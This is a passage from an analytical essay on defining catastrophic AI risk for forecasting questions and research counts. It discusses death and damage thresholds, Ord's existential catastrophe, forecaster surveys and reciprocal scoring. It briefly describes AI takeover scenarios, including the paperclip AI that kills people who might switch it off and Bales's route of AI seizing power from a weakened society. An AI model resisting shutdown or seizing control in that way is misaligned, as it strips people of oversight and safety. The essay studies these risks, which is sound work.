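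In their written comments, some forecasters doubted that any disaster would reach the 10% mark because they expected earlier, smaller ones to prompt protective rules. If they are right, an accident that killed a few hundred people could make the death of hundreds of millions less likely. This is a further reason to treat the two events separately, since a single probability of "catastrophe" would hide how one affects the other.

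Forecasts on Metaculus show a similar effect over a shorter period. In *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, forecasters gave an 80% chance to an event that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (in 2021 dollars). They gave a 40% chance in a companion question, listed beside *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), which raises the thresholds to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

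The LEAP experts' answers imply a probability of only about 15% by 2031 for their smaller event, even though it requires half as many deaths as the first Metaculus question. The Metaculus forecasters may be more pessimistic, but the damage thresholds probably explain much of the difference. A single bad software failure could cost $1 billion, whereas $100 billion is the cost of a very destructive hurricane. When an event can qualify by either deaths or damage, the forecast depends largely on whichever threshold is easier to reach.

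Two thresholds of "10%" can require different numbers of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute counts the people alive at the start of a five-year period who die before its end. Around 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so about 300 million of the 820 million deaths needed to reach 10% would happen anyway. Read literally, the criterion requires only about 520 million extra deaths. The Metaculus series on global catastrophes instead requires the population to fall by 10%, so births offset deaths. With 130 million births a year, or 650 million over the period, a fall of 820 million would take about 1.47 billion deaths. About 1.17 billion of these would be extra, more than twice as many as under the institute's wording. The gap would be smaller if the catastrophe also reduced births.

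The institute checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. This is some evidence of how well both groups forecast events a few years away, but very little evidence of which group is more accurate about the chance that a tenth of humanity will die by 2100.

### Harms without a price

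The most serious objection to thresholds is that a permanent dictatorship or a loss of control over AI might kill few people and destroy little property. A defender can reply that a threshold need not be in deaths or dollars. For example, LEAP also asked about democratic backsliding, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are currently in the index's "authoritarian" class. The median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, at least two of the other eight will be in that class by 2040. Anyone could settle that question by looking up the index, as long as its publisher kept the same method.

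There is no such index for control over AI, but a definition can include it by describing the levels of harm in words. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* has a scale whose top level, "catastrophic", includes more than a million deaths, but also a total surveillance state or a global collapse of democracy. A scale like this covers far more of what people fear than a number does. But it is harder to apply consistently, because judges could disagree about whether surveillance had become "total".

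### Many small incidents

A threshold for a single incident also misses harm that accumulates. Suppose criminals use AI agents to steal $200,000 from each of 10,000 small firms. The $2 billion total would have counted under the July draft of SB 53 if the thefts formed one scheme. Under the final law, a lawyer could argue that there were 10,000 incidents, each far below the limit.

One remedy is to add up all the damage over a year, but this can make a threshold too easy to reach. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Individuals lose about $200 billion directly, businesses bear another $200 billion in losses and response costs, and extra spending on defence adds $100 billion. If AI increased the total by 20%, the extra $100 billion would meet some commonly used thresholds, even if no single attack was remarkable. Reaching OpenAI's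 lowest figure, $200 billion, would take a 40% increase.

Whether that would be a catastrophe is partly a matter of taste. A hundred billion dollars is a lot of money, and the victims are no better off for having lost it in small amounts. But most people use "catastrophe" for something that happens at a particular time, and society can adapt to a steady rise in fraud in ways that it can't adapt to an epidemic. The bigger problem is that a rise of $100 billion couldn't be detected, because the report's 90% confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Nobody could show how much of the rise was due to AI, either.

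Question writers can avoid this problem by using narrower figures that are published regularly. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in reported losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the figure for 2022. LEAP's median expert forecast for 2031 is $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These sums are far smaller than the worldwide estimate because they include only losses that victims report to one agency. They also depend on victims' willingness to report, but anyone can look up the recorded totals.

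### False precision

Exact figures can also make the risks seem better understood than they are. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot yet list the large-scale harms that frontier AI might cause, let alone assign probabilities to them. Some of the risks have never been observed, and nobody has thought of others. Analysts also tend to infer future risks only from past experience, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem. For example, a town that has only seen two-metre floods might assume that a wall of two and a half metres will protect it.

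Their proposed remedy, "dark speculation", is to generate catastrophic scenarios systematically, refine them, and estimate each one's likelihood and damage much as an insurance underwriter would. This might reduce the number of disasters that analysts overlook, though the estimates would still rest on judgement.

Applying a threshold, however, requires only a judgement about whether a harm would fall above or below it, not an exact estimate. Suppose a paper describes an engineered disease that might kill between 10,000 and 10 million people. That whole range is above California's threshold of 50 deaths and below a threshold of 820 million, so readers would agree that the paper counts under the first and not under the second. With a threshold of one million, they would have to guess, because the toll could fall on either side.

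This reply works best for very low or very high thresholds, which are the least useful for counting research. A threshold of 50 deaths would include most papers on weapons and many on industrial accidents. A threshold of 820 million would exclude nearly everything except work on the worst pandemics, nuclear war and the loss of control over superhuman AI, and some authors would dispute even those. A threshold of a million deaths would separate the papers more usefully, but it falls in the middle of the range where readers' estimates are least reliable.

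## Definitions by kind of outcome, settled by judges

An outcome definition can include a catastrophe that kills nobody, such as AI systems taking over every government but keeping eight billion people alive and well fed. Its weakness is that people have to judge whether a case fits, and some of the listed outcomes are very hard to judge.

### Ord's definition

In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It can take three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse in which people survive without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. Nick Bostrom had proposed a similar definition in 2002, as *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recounts, and the Future of Life Institute's wording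 is close to Bostrom's.

Extinction is the easiest of the three to recognise, although no judges would survive to confirm it. The other two must be "unrecoverable", which depends on the whole of the future. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses AI to take over the world. An observer soon afterwards might think the regime very likely to last for ever but could not be certain. If only an actual loss of most of the future's value counts, judges would have to wait until the regime fell or humanity died out.

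"Potential" is also hard to define. If it means the best future that is still possible, almost nothing reduces it. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. Most people would call the takeover an existential catastrophe, but under this definition humanity's potential would be intact, because the best future is still possible. Defining potential as how well things would go if humanity took the best available course also fails. A permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely because humanity will not take that course.

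Greaves prefers to define the loss in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a good future is worth 100, life under the dictatorship 5 and extinction 0. If the chance of a good future was 80% before the takeover and the dictatorship was the only alternative, the expected value was 81. If the chance of escape after the takeover was 1%, the expected value fell to about 6, a drop of 93%. Judges could rule on this the day after the takeover. But a judge who put the chance of escape at 50% would find a drop of only 35%, and no public record could show which estimate was right.

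Judges who agree on all the probabilities could still disagree about values. Greaves points out that some philosophers doubt whether early human extinction would be very bad, for instance because of what people do to other animals. If intelligent, sentient machines replaced humanity and flourished, some judges would call it a catastrophe, while others would see the machines as humanity's successors. Question writers can avoid these disputes by describing the outcome in neutral terms, but Greaves warns that this often narrows the definition.

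### The sceptics and the concerned

The Forecasting Research Institute had to make that trade-off in a study of why thoughtful people disagree so much about AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The study ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants.

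Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. All had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in the institute's earlier tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median participant in the other camp spent 31.

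The researchers first wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Ord's. But interviews with experts and several exchanges over the wording produced no satisfactory resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's potential. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of the risk, so the researchers left dystopia out. They defined collapse as world output below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or a population below one million, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100.

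These figures help forecasters picture the outcome, but nobody could score the forecasts without keeping records for a million years. They also exclude the well-fed world under AI rule, because its population and economy are too large to count as a collapse. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the study partly because they moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", so they may have been no less worried than before.

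The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. One suggestion it received was to ask whether the AI systems in control would easily be able to kill or torture people. Judges could assess that at a particular date without knowing how long the control would last, but they would still have to decide whether people had freely chosen those systems as successors.

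### How the wording changed the disagreement

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. After eight weeks of argument, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Some concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything a sceptic had told them.

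Changing the question had a much larger effect. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and about a broader set of severe harms. That set includes extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Outcome caused by AI | Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
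|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 167 |
| Death of more than 60% of people | By 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Any of the broader set of harms | By 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the broader set of harms | Next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

The contrast between a gap of 20 points and medians of 30% and 40% comes from changing both the outcomes and the period. With the date kept at 2100, the broader set of harms brings the two camps' estimates much closer as a ratio but moves them further apart in percentage points. The gap in points narrows only when the period grows to a thousand years. The two camps agree fairly well that AI may do something terrible, but disagree about when. The sceptics put a 12% chance on one of these harms between 2100 and 2200 and 20% on the centuries after that, while the concerned put 3%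 and 1% on the same periods. (The sceptics' medians for the separate periods add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, because such medians need not sum to the median for the whole period.)

The two groups also disagree about which terrible outcome to worry about. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance of a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI, at 4% against 2%. An outcome definition limited to extinction therefore makes the sceptics look almost unconcerned, though many of them denied that they were, and one called a 1% risk high.

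The groups disagreed even more sharply about loss of control. Participants gave the year in which they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Some participants said the change would not necessarily be bad, so for them "loss of control" could count as a catastrophe only after a further judgement about whether it was bad.

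### Resolution councils

The resolution council in *AI safety forecasting questions* would rule on questions such as how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The government probably won't publish the figure, and in a partly state-run economy it is hard to say which spending counts as the government's. But a council with time and expertise could get closer to the true amount than most forecasters.

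A council is less useful for judging the risk of extinction or permanent takeover from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. *AI safety forecasting questions* concedes that the council might know no more about this risk than the forecasters do. If a forecaster put the risk at 10% and the council later put it at 3%, the forecaster would lose points for disagreeing with the council, even though nobody would have learned whether 10% was too high.

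Some events are visible to everyone but open to different descriptions, and a council can settle questions about them that a public record can't. Rosenberg and colleagues used an existing panel, the Clark Center's panel of US economists, for one such question. They defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The question resolves as yes if more than 60% of the panel agree in a survey that such AI exists. The sceptics put the probability of this by 2100 at 90%, and the concerned put it at 88%.

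An institution has an advantage over a list of named judges because it can replace its members, and nobody on a council today can be sure of being available in 2100. The rules for a long-running question therefore have to cover how the council fills vacancies, what majority it needs, and what happens to the stakes if it can't reach one.

### Scoring forecasters on one another's judgements

Reciprocal scoring doesn't need a judge's ruling. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can resolve, either at all or soon enough to be useful. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records and splits them into two independent teams. Each forecaster tries to predict the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the square of the error.

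Suppose the question is how likely people are to lose control of AI permanently by 2100, and the members of team B answer 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 30%. Their median is 5%. Three forecasters on team A answer 4%, 8% and 20%, so their distances from that median are 1, 3 and 15 points, or 1, 9 and 225 when squared. If the prize is inversely proportional to the squared distance, the forecaster who answered 4% earns nine times as much as the one who answered 8% and 225 times as much as the one who answered 20%. The organiser scores team B against team A's median in the same way and can pay everyone the same day.

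The median keeps one extreme answer from deciding the result. One member of Team B wrote 30%, which raises the team's average to 10%. If the organiser had used the average, the forecaster who wrote 8% would have come first.

Forecasters could win under these rules without working hard. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win only if all three give the same number. They can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these numbers wins if all three choose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer, they can win only by doing it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as the natural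 one to converge on for people who all expect one another to aim for accuracy.

The scheme can go wrong if forecasters collude, or if they ignore evidence that they think the other team will miss. Anonymous teams make collusion harder, and large teams are less likely to miss evidence. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

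Expected bias is harder to remove. A forecaster on team A who privately believes the risk is 15%, but expects team B to say 5%, does best by writing 5%. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody would expect a systematic error from forecasters with excellent records. That reply is reasonable for elections or oil prices but much weaker for AI catastrophe, because nobody has a record of forecasting such events, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods.

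Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten questions whose answers would be known at the end of that month, about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and share prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes for being closest to the real outcomes, another competed for prizes for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group was offered only a lottery. On the main measure, the two groups with accuracy prizes did about equally well, and both beat the control group. On a more detailed measure that took in the whole range of each forecast, the group scored against the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against real outcomes.

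That is good evidence that people will try to match a well-informed panel. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing to match the real outcomes. On a question about the permanent loss of control over AI, neither team could be scored against the real outcome, and the experiment could not show what happens in that case.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept part of this criticism. They call such scores a "silver standard", to be used cautiously alongside the "gold standard" of real outcomes, and suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one. Forecasters would get some feedback within days, and researchers could later use the questions that do resolve to check whether people who predicted their peers' forecasts well were also accurate about real outcomes.

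### The dispute over a LEAP question

Forecasts of other people's judgements are easy to misreport. An early version of a report on the institute's expert survey, LEAP, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed that the experts had answered a different question, and the Effective Altruism Forum user titotal then explained the error in detail.

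The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. A footnote described another question, about the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". A consistent person would answer the three versions differently, even though they sound alike.

titotal's example is an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really was rapid, and with 20% probability if it wasn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Working backwards is more troubling. With the same view of the panel, an expert who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

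When a question asks for the percentage of panellists, the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid, and expects 49 of 57 panellists to choose "rapid" if it is and 11 if it is not. Under a rule that penalises squared errors, as LEAP's does, the best answer is the weighted average, about 20 panellists or 35%. Under a rule that penalises absolute errors, it is 11 panellists, or 19%.

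Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal concluded that nobody can tell which question the respondents thought they were answering.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report. A comment on its *Introducing LEAP* gives the new wording, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panellists will say progress best matches the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking about the panel's votes on the grounds that researchers can count them and score the experts, even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that even someone who would call progress "rapid" whatever happened could still usefully forecast what their peers would say.

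titotal accepted that scoring matters but replied that one number can't separate a belief about AI from a belief about the panel. An expert who answers 50% may trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or may think the panel will vote at random. titotal's remedy is to ask for the expert's own probability first and then add a question about the panel that researchers can score. This costs one more question and would have prevented the confusion. Anyone who uses judges to settle a question about catastrophe could do the same.

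### Judges who drift or share a bias

Judgements of the same facts can change over time. Participants in the adversarial collaboration considered a future in which AI systems had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group treated this as one of the strongest signs of danger. After about an hour, the median concerned participant would have lowered their forecast of existential catastrophe to 17%, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. If an extra hour can reverse the direction of a judgement, several decades could change judgements much more. Judges who grew up with AI systems running courts and hospitals might not be alarmed by an arrangement that people in 2026 would call a loss of control.

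Question writers can limit drift by attaching a set of imaginary cases to the question, each with the ruling they would want. The cases could include a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling and a government that hands most decisions to AI but can take them back. Later judges would have these rulings as precedents, but they would still have to decide which one a real case resembled.

A shared bias is more serious because it looks like agreement. By the end of the study, every sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe at 2% or less, and every concerned participant put it at 2.4% or more. A council of sceptics would have a median of 0.12% and a council of the concerned 20%, and the members of each would find their colleagues' views close to their own. Putting all 22 participants on one council would give a median of 2.2%, which would reflect the mix of people more than the risk from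 AI. Reciprocal scoring within either camp would reward its members for repeating the camp's view.

Each side also discounts the other's experts. One question in the study asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned participants would find this among the most informative events on the list, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would not change their forecasts at all. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that a question is less useful when its answer depends on people who clearly belong to one side.

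The two sides of a bet can avoid this problem by choosing equal numbers of judges and requiring a large majority. On a council of eleven sceptics and eleven concerned members, a two-thirds majority takes 15 votes, so at least four have to come from each group. Some cases will get no ruling, and the parties would have to agree in advance to return the stakes when that happens. This drawback is acceptable for an event such as a takeover, where a ruling that half the public rejected would settle little.

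Judges have an easier task when they are counting research. Someone who reads a paper on how to keep control of superhuman AI only has to decide whether the research is meant to prevent a loss of control, not whether one has happened or would be permanent. Researchers can measure whether independent readers agree about this. They can also test for drift by having judges in 2030 re-sort a sample of papers that other judges sorted in 2026, then comparing the results.

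## The objection that present and catastrophic harm cannot be separated

Some critics reject the comparative definition's division between present and catastrophic harm. They argue that many ordinary harms could together cause a catastrophe, so research on ordinary harms may already be research on catastrophe. Others object that a category reserved for future disasters takes attention and money away from people AI systems are hurting today.

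### Catastrophe by accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could end civilisation or permanently cripple it. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, this would happen through an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligent system. The best-known example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills people because they might switch it off. Ord's idea of existential catastrophe is also decisive, because it means a single event and excludes a combination of events that is merely "bad in sum".

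According to the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

Her main example is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed trust in the news, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

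The blackout is only the trigger, and a healthier society might have recovered from it. A count that included research on cyberattacks but not on forged videos would therefore miss some work that could have prevented the collapse. Kasirzadeh calls separating social risks from existential ones "epistemically unsound", and wants safety researchers to pay as much attention to how social risks build up as to failures of superintelligent systems.

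The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate its probability. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local problem can quickly become global, but not that the damage would be permanent, because most economies recovered.

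### Bales's polycrisis model

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) divides a similar argument into three claims, which makes it easier to see where the argument might fail. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse.

- HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm.
- INTERACTION: together, these will do much more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.
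- CATASTROPHE: the result will be bad enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales starts from a world without the usual conditions for an AI takeover. No government or company dominates all the others, change is slow enough for people to keep up with, and no AI system pursues a goal without limit. But AI learns to match or outperform people at more and more tasks.

HARMS is the easiest claim to accept. The WannaCry cyberattack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and AI could make such attacks more frequent and severe. Bales also discusses surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, falling wages and the concentration of wealth.

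Most of the argument depends on how harms interact. Bales suggests four ways in which some harms could leave society less able to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality might lead to unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies might use up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people with private doctors and gated communities might see little reason to act. Disinformation might stop people from agreeing on what the problem is.

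Suppose cyberattacks alone would do 100 units of harm and disinformation alone would do 50, for a total of 150. If disinformation prevents a country from agreeing on its defences, and the harm from cyberattacks triples as a result, the total rises to 350. More than half of that harm comes from the interaction, and researchers who studied each harm separately would miss it.

Bales describes three possible routes for CATASTROPHE. A few people or states might gain extreme and lasting power. People might hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could change course. Or AI systems might seize power from a society too weak to resist, even if they would have failed against a healthy one.

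Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to study, and acknowledges that harms can also offset each other. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other accidents, as some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so the model shows that ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe, but not that they probably will.

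### Attention to people already harmed

The other objection is about priorities. Kasirzadeh cites a June 2023 *Nature* editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. A month earlier, more than 100 AI professors and other scholars and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped write the statement and collect signatures, say in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the most common concern they heard was that the statement distracted from present harms.

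Present harms from AI can be large. The Dutch tax authority used risk profiles created with AI systems, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty by demanding large repayments. A researcher who spends a year on superhuman AI, whose victims are so far hypothetical, can't spend that year on harms to families like these.

The comparative definition is especially open to this complaint because it includes the families' suffering in the baseline. Harm from a current system can never count as catastrophic, however severe it is, and more severe harm now raises the threshold for future harm. Most people hear "catastrophic" as a judgement of importance, so a critic can fairly ask why the definition should exclude these families in advance.

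### What 272 experts expected

The largest recent survey on the severity of different AI risks gives both groups of critics some support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of this MIT-led survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

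The study covered 24 areas of risk, and the experts rated severity only in areas they knew. For each area, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale.

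If governments and organisations added no new safeguards against AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 areas at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Dangerous capabilities came highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. But the 18 also included familiar problems such as false or misleading information, at 12.8%, which in this study means errors that AI systems spread inadvertently. The experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance even if governments and organisations took practical, cost-effective precautions.

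These figures are easy to overinterpret. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how likely it was that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. That probability would be about 85% for 18 independent risks with a 10% chance each, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own subject.

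The researchers had planned to set the damage threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. That is still less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, although the study's scale describes losses of that size as "economic collapse". An expert who put the chance of catastrophe from false information at 12.8% might have been thinking of $100 billion in losses rather than a million deaths.

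The study still shows that a paper's topic is a poor guide to whether it concerns a catastrophe. Anyone who excluded all work on misinformation as a "present harm" would be overruling the experts who know the subject best. But the same experts divided their points between mild and catastrophic versions of a single risk, so they evidently thought the two could be separated. Because they rated each area on its own, the study didn't test whether several moderate harms could combine into a catastrophe.

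### Which reply answers which critic

One reply is that a category can be useful even if its boundary is unclear. The risk of a stroke rises gradually with blood pressure, and the damage may build up for decades before a stroke occurs. Medical researchers can still count papers on strokes, and they would include a paper on blood pressure if its purpose was to prevent strokes. Similarly, a paper on forged videos could count as research on catastrophe if it treated them as part of a route to social collapse, but not if it was only about protecting actors from impersonation.

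This is a good answer to Kasirzadeh's claim that the separation is unsound. She accepts that not all social risks are existential, and her hypothesis includes a critical threshold whose value she doesn't try to set, so an unclear boundary is a problem for her view too. Her argument works better against people who sort papers by topic, since they would leave out every paper on forged videos, whatever its purpose.

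Someone worried about the Dutch families would object just as strongly if the line between present and catastrophic harm were perfectly sharp, so the reply does little to answer them. A better answer is that counting a class of research doesn't rank it above others. A health ministry can count studies of strokes without deciding that asthma matters less. Critics who think research on future disasters gets too much money also need such a count. They can't show that it crowds out research on present harm unless the two can be told apart, so their objection conflicts with the claim that present and catastrophic harm can't be separated.

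But a count can influence funding even if it wasn't meant to. If a foundation announces that research on catastrophic risk has doubled, other funders may take this as a sign of where to put their money. Whoever publishes the count could reduce this effect by also reporting how many papers in the same sample were about present harms.

Brauner and Chan instead reply that present and future harms have common causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. A system meant to allocate health care by need measured need by past spending, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom hospitals had historically spent less. A far more capable system with a badly chosen goal could do far more damage. Another common cause is competition, which pushes companies and governments to use AI systems before testing them properly. Independent audits and more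 public funding for safety research would help with both kinds of harm.

This is persuasive for research on the common causes, but Brauner and Chan admit that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Compensating the Dutch families would do nothing to control superhuman AI. Brauner and Chan also give no figures on funding, so we can't tell from their argument how much money, if any, the concern about extinction has diverted. There is a little evidence about attention from the MIT panel, whose experts were asked to name the three risks that worried them most. Of these experts, 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 22% chose disinformation and influence, and 22% chose dangerous capabilities. In this group, at least, concern about future disasters hadn't displaced concern about existing problems.

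### Totals and single incidents

The objection from Kasirzadeh and Bales needs a further answer, because a catastrophe might build up without any single disaster. Wages, trust and political freedom could decline for twenty years without ending in an event such as a blackout. This decline would not count under California's SB 53, which requires a single incident. The comparative definition has no such requirement, so the accumulated harm could qualify if its total were much worse than the harm from current systems. But the definition doesn't mention totals, so one reader might count the accumulated harm while another might exclude it for lack of a single event.

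Some of the MIT experts ran into this problem. One wrote that AI-enabled scams already exceeded the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently after dividing $100 billion by the five years of the survey. Another calculated that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society as a whole was flourishing. A third asked whether to measure harm in absolute terms or against a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some patients, who may then die waiting for a transplant. Without the formula, these patients might need an expensive test that their insurance doesn't cover, so removing it might not save them.

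A definition that allows harms to be added up therefore has to compare the total for one period with the total for the previous period of the same length. Suppose that the worst accident with a current AI system killed 20 people, and that all such accidents together killed 2,000 people in five years. If the baseline were the single worst accident, another five years like the last would count as a hundred times worse than the baseline, although nothing would have changed.

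The definition also has to say which harms belong in the same total. Bales points out that anyone can divide a harm into smaller ones, such as Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's. A harm shouldn't fail the test because someone has divided it this way. But if unrelated harms could be added together, a study of false arrests could count as research on catastrophe by adding the deaths from an engineered pandemic to its total. The sensible rule is to add harms only if they make one another worse or are parts of the same process, and to count each loss once. If a cyberattack causes a market crash, the same billion dollars shouldn't be counted as a loss from each.

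This wording would cover these points: "A harm may be a single event or a series of connected events. A series is catastrophic if the additional harm it causes over five years, compared with what would have happened without AI, is much worse than all the harm that AI systems caused in the five years before the baseline date." The clause about outsiders would still apply.

With "much worse" set at a thousand times, this wording gives reasonable results. If AI-enabled scams cost $20 billion a year at the baseline date, a doubling would be serious but would not count. A thousandfold increase would bring the cost to $20 trillion a year, about a sixth of the world economy, which almost anyone would call a catastrophe. Interactions between harms can also push their total past the threshold when none would reach it alone. If the baseline total is one unit and five connected harms would each do 150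 units of damage alone, their sum is 750, which falls short. If they double one another's effects, the total is 1,500, which passes.

Totals don't help the critics who are concerned about the Dutch families, whose losses stay in the baseline however anyone adds them up. Totals also leave a problem for Kasirzadeh and Bales. Neither of their accounts requires a superhuman system, so a question about research on human-level or superhuman AI might exclude both papers. Forecasters may have good reasons to limit a question this way, but they shouldn't then describe the result as a count of all research on catastrophic risk from AI.

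## Which systems are current, and the worst harm they have caused

To use the comparative definition, people have to know which AI systems are current and how much harm those systems have done, and they can reasonably disagree about both.

### Three dates for "current"

"Current" could mean current when someone writes the question, when someone resolves it, or when a paper appears. The choice can decide a bet.

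Suppose two people bet in January 2026 on how many papers about catastrophic AI risk will appear by the end of 2030, and agree that "much worse" means a thousand times worse. When they bet, the worst harm from AI is a loss of $1 billion. In October 2026 a new case raises it to $6 billion, where it stays. The threshold for a catastrophe is therefore $1 trillion until October and $6 trillion afterwards. A research group publishes a paper in March 2026 on an AI-run attack on payment systems that would cost $3 trillion, and another on the same attack in 2028.

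| Date that fixes "current" | Bar for the 2026 paper | Bar for the 2028 paper | Papers that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing of the question, January 2026 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | Both |
| Resolution, end of 2030 | $6 trillion | $6 trillion | Neither |
| Publication of each paper | $1 trillion | $6 trillion | Only the 2026 paper |

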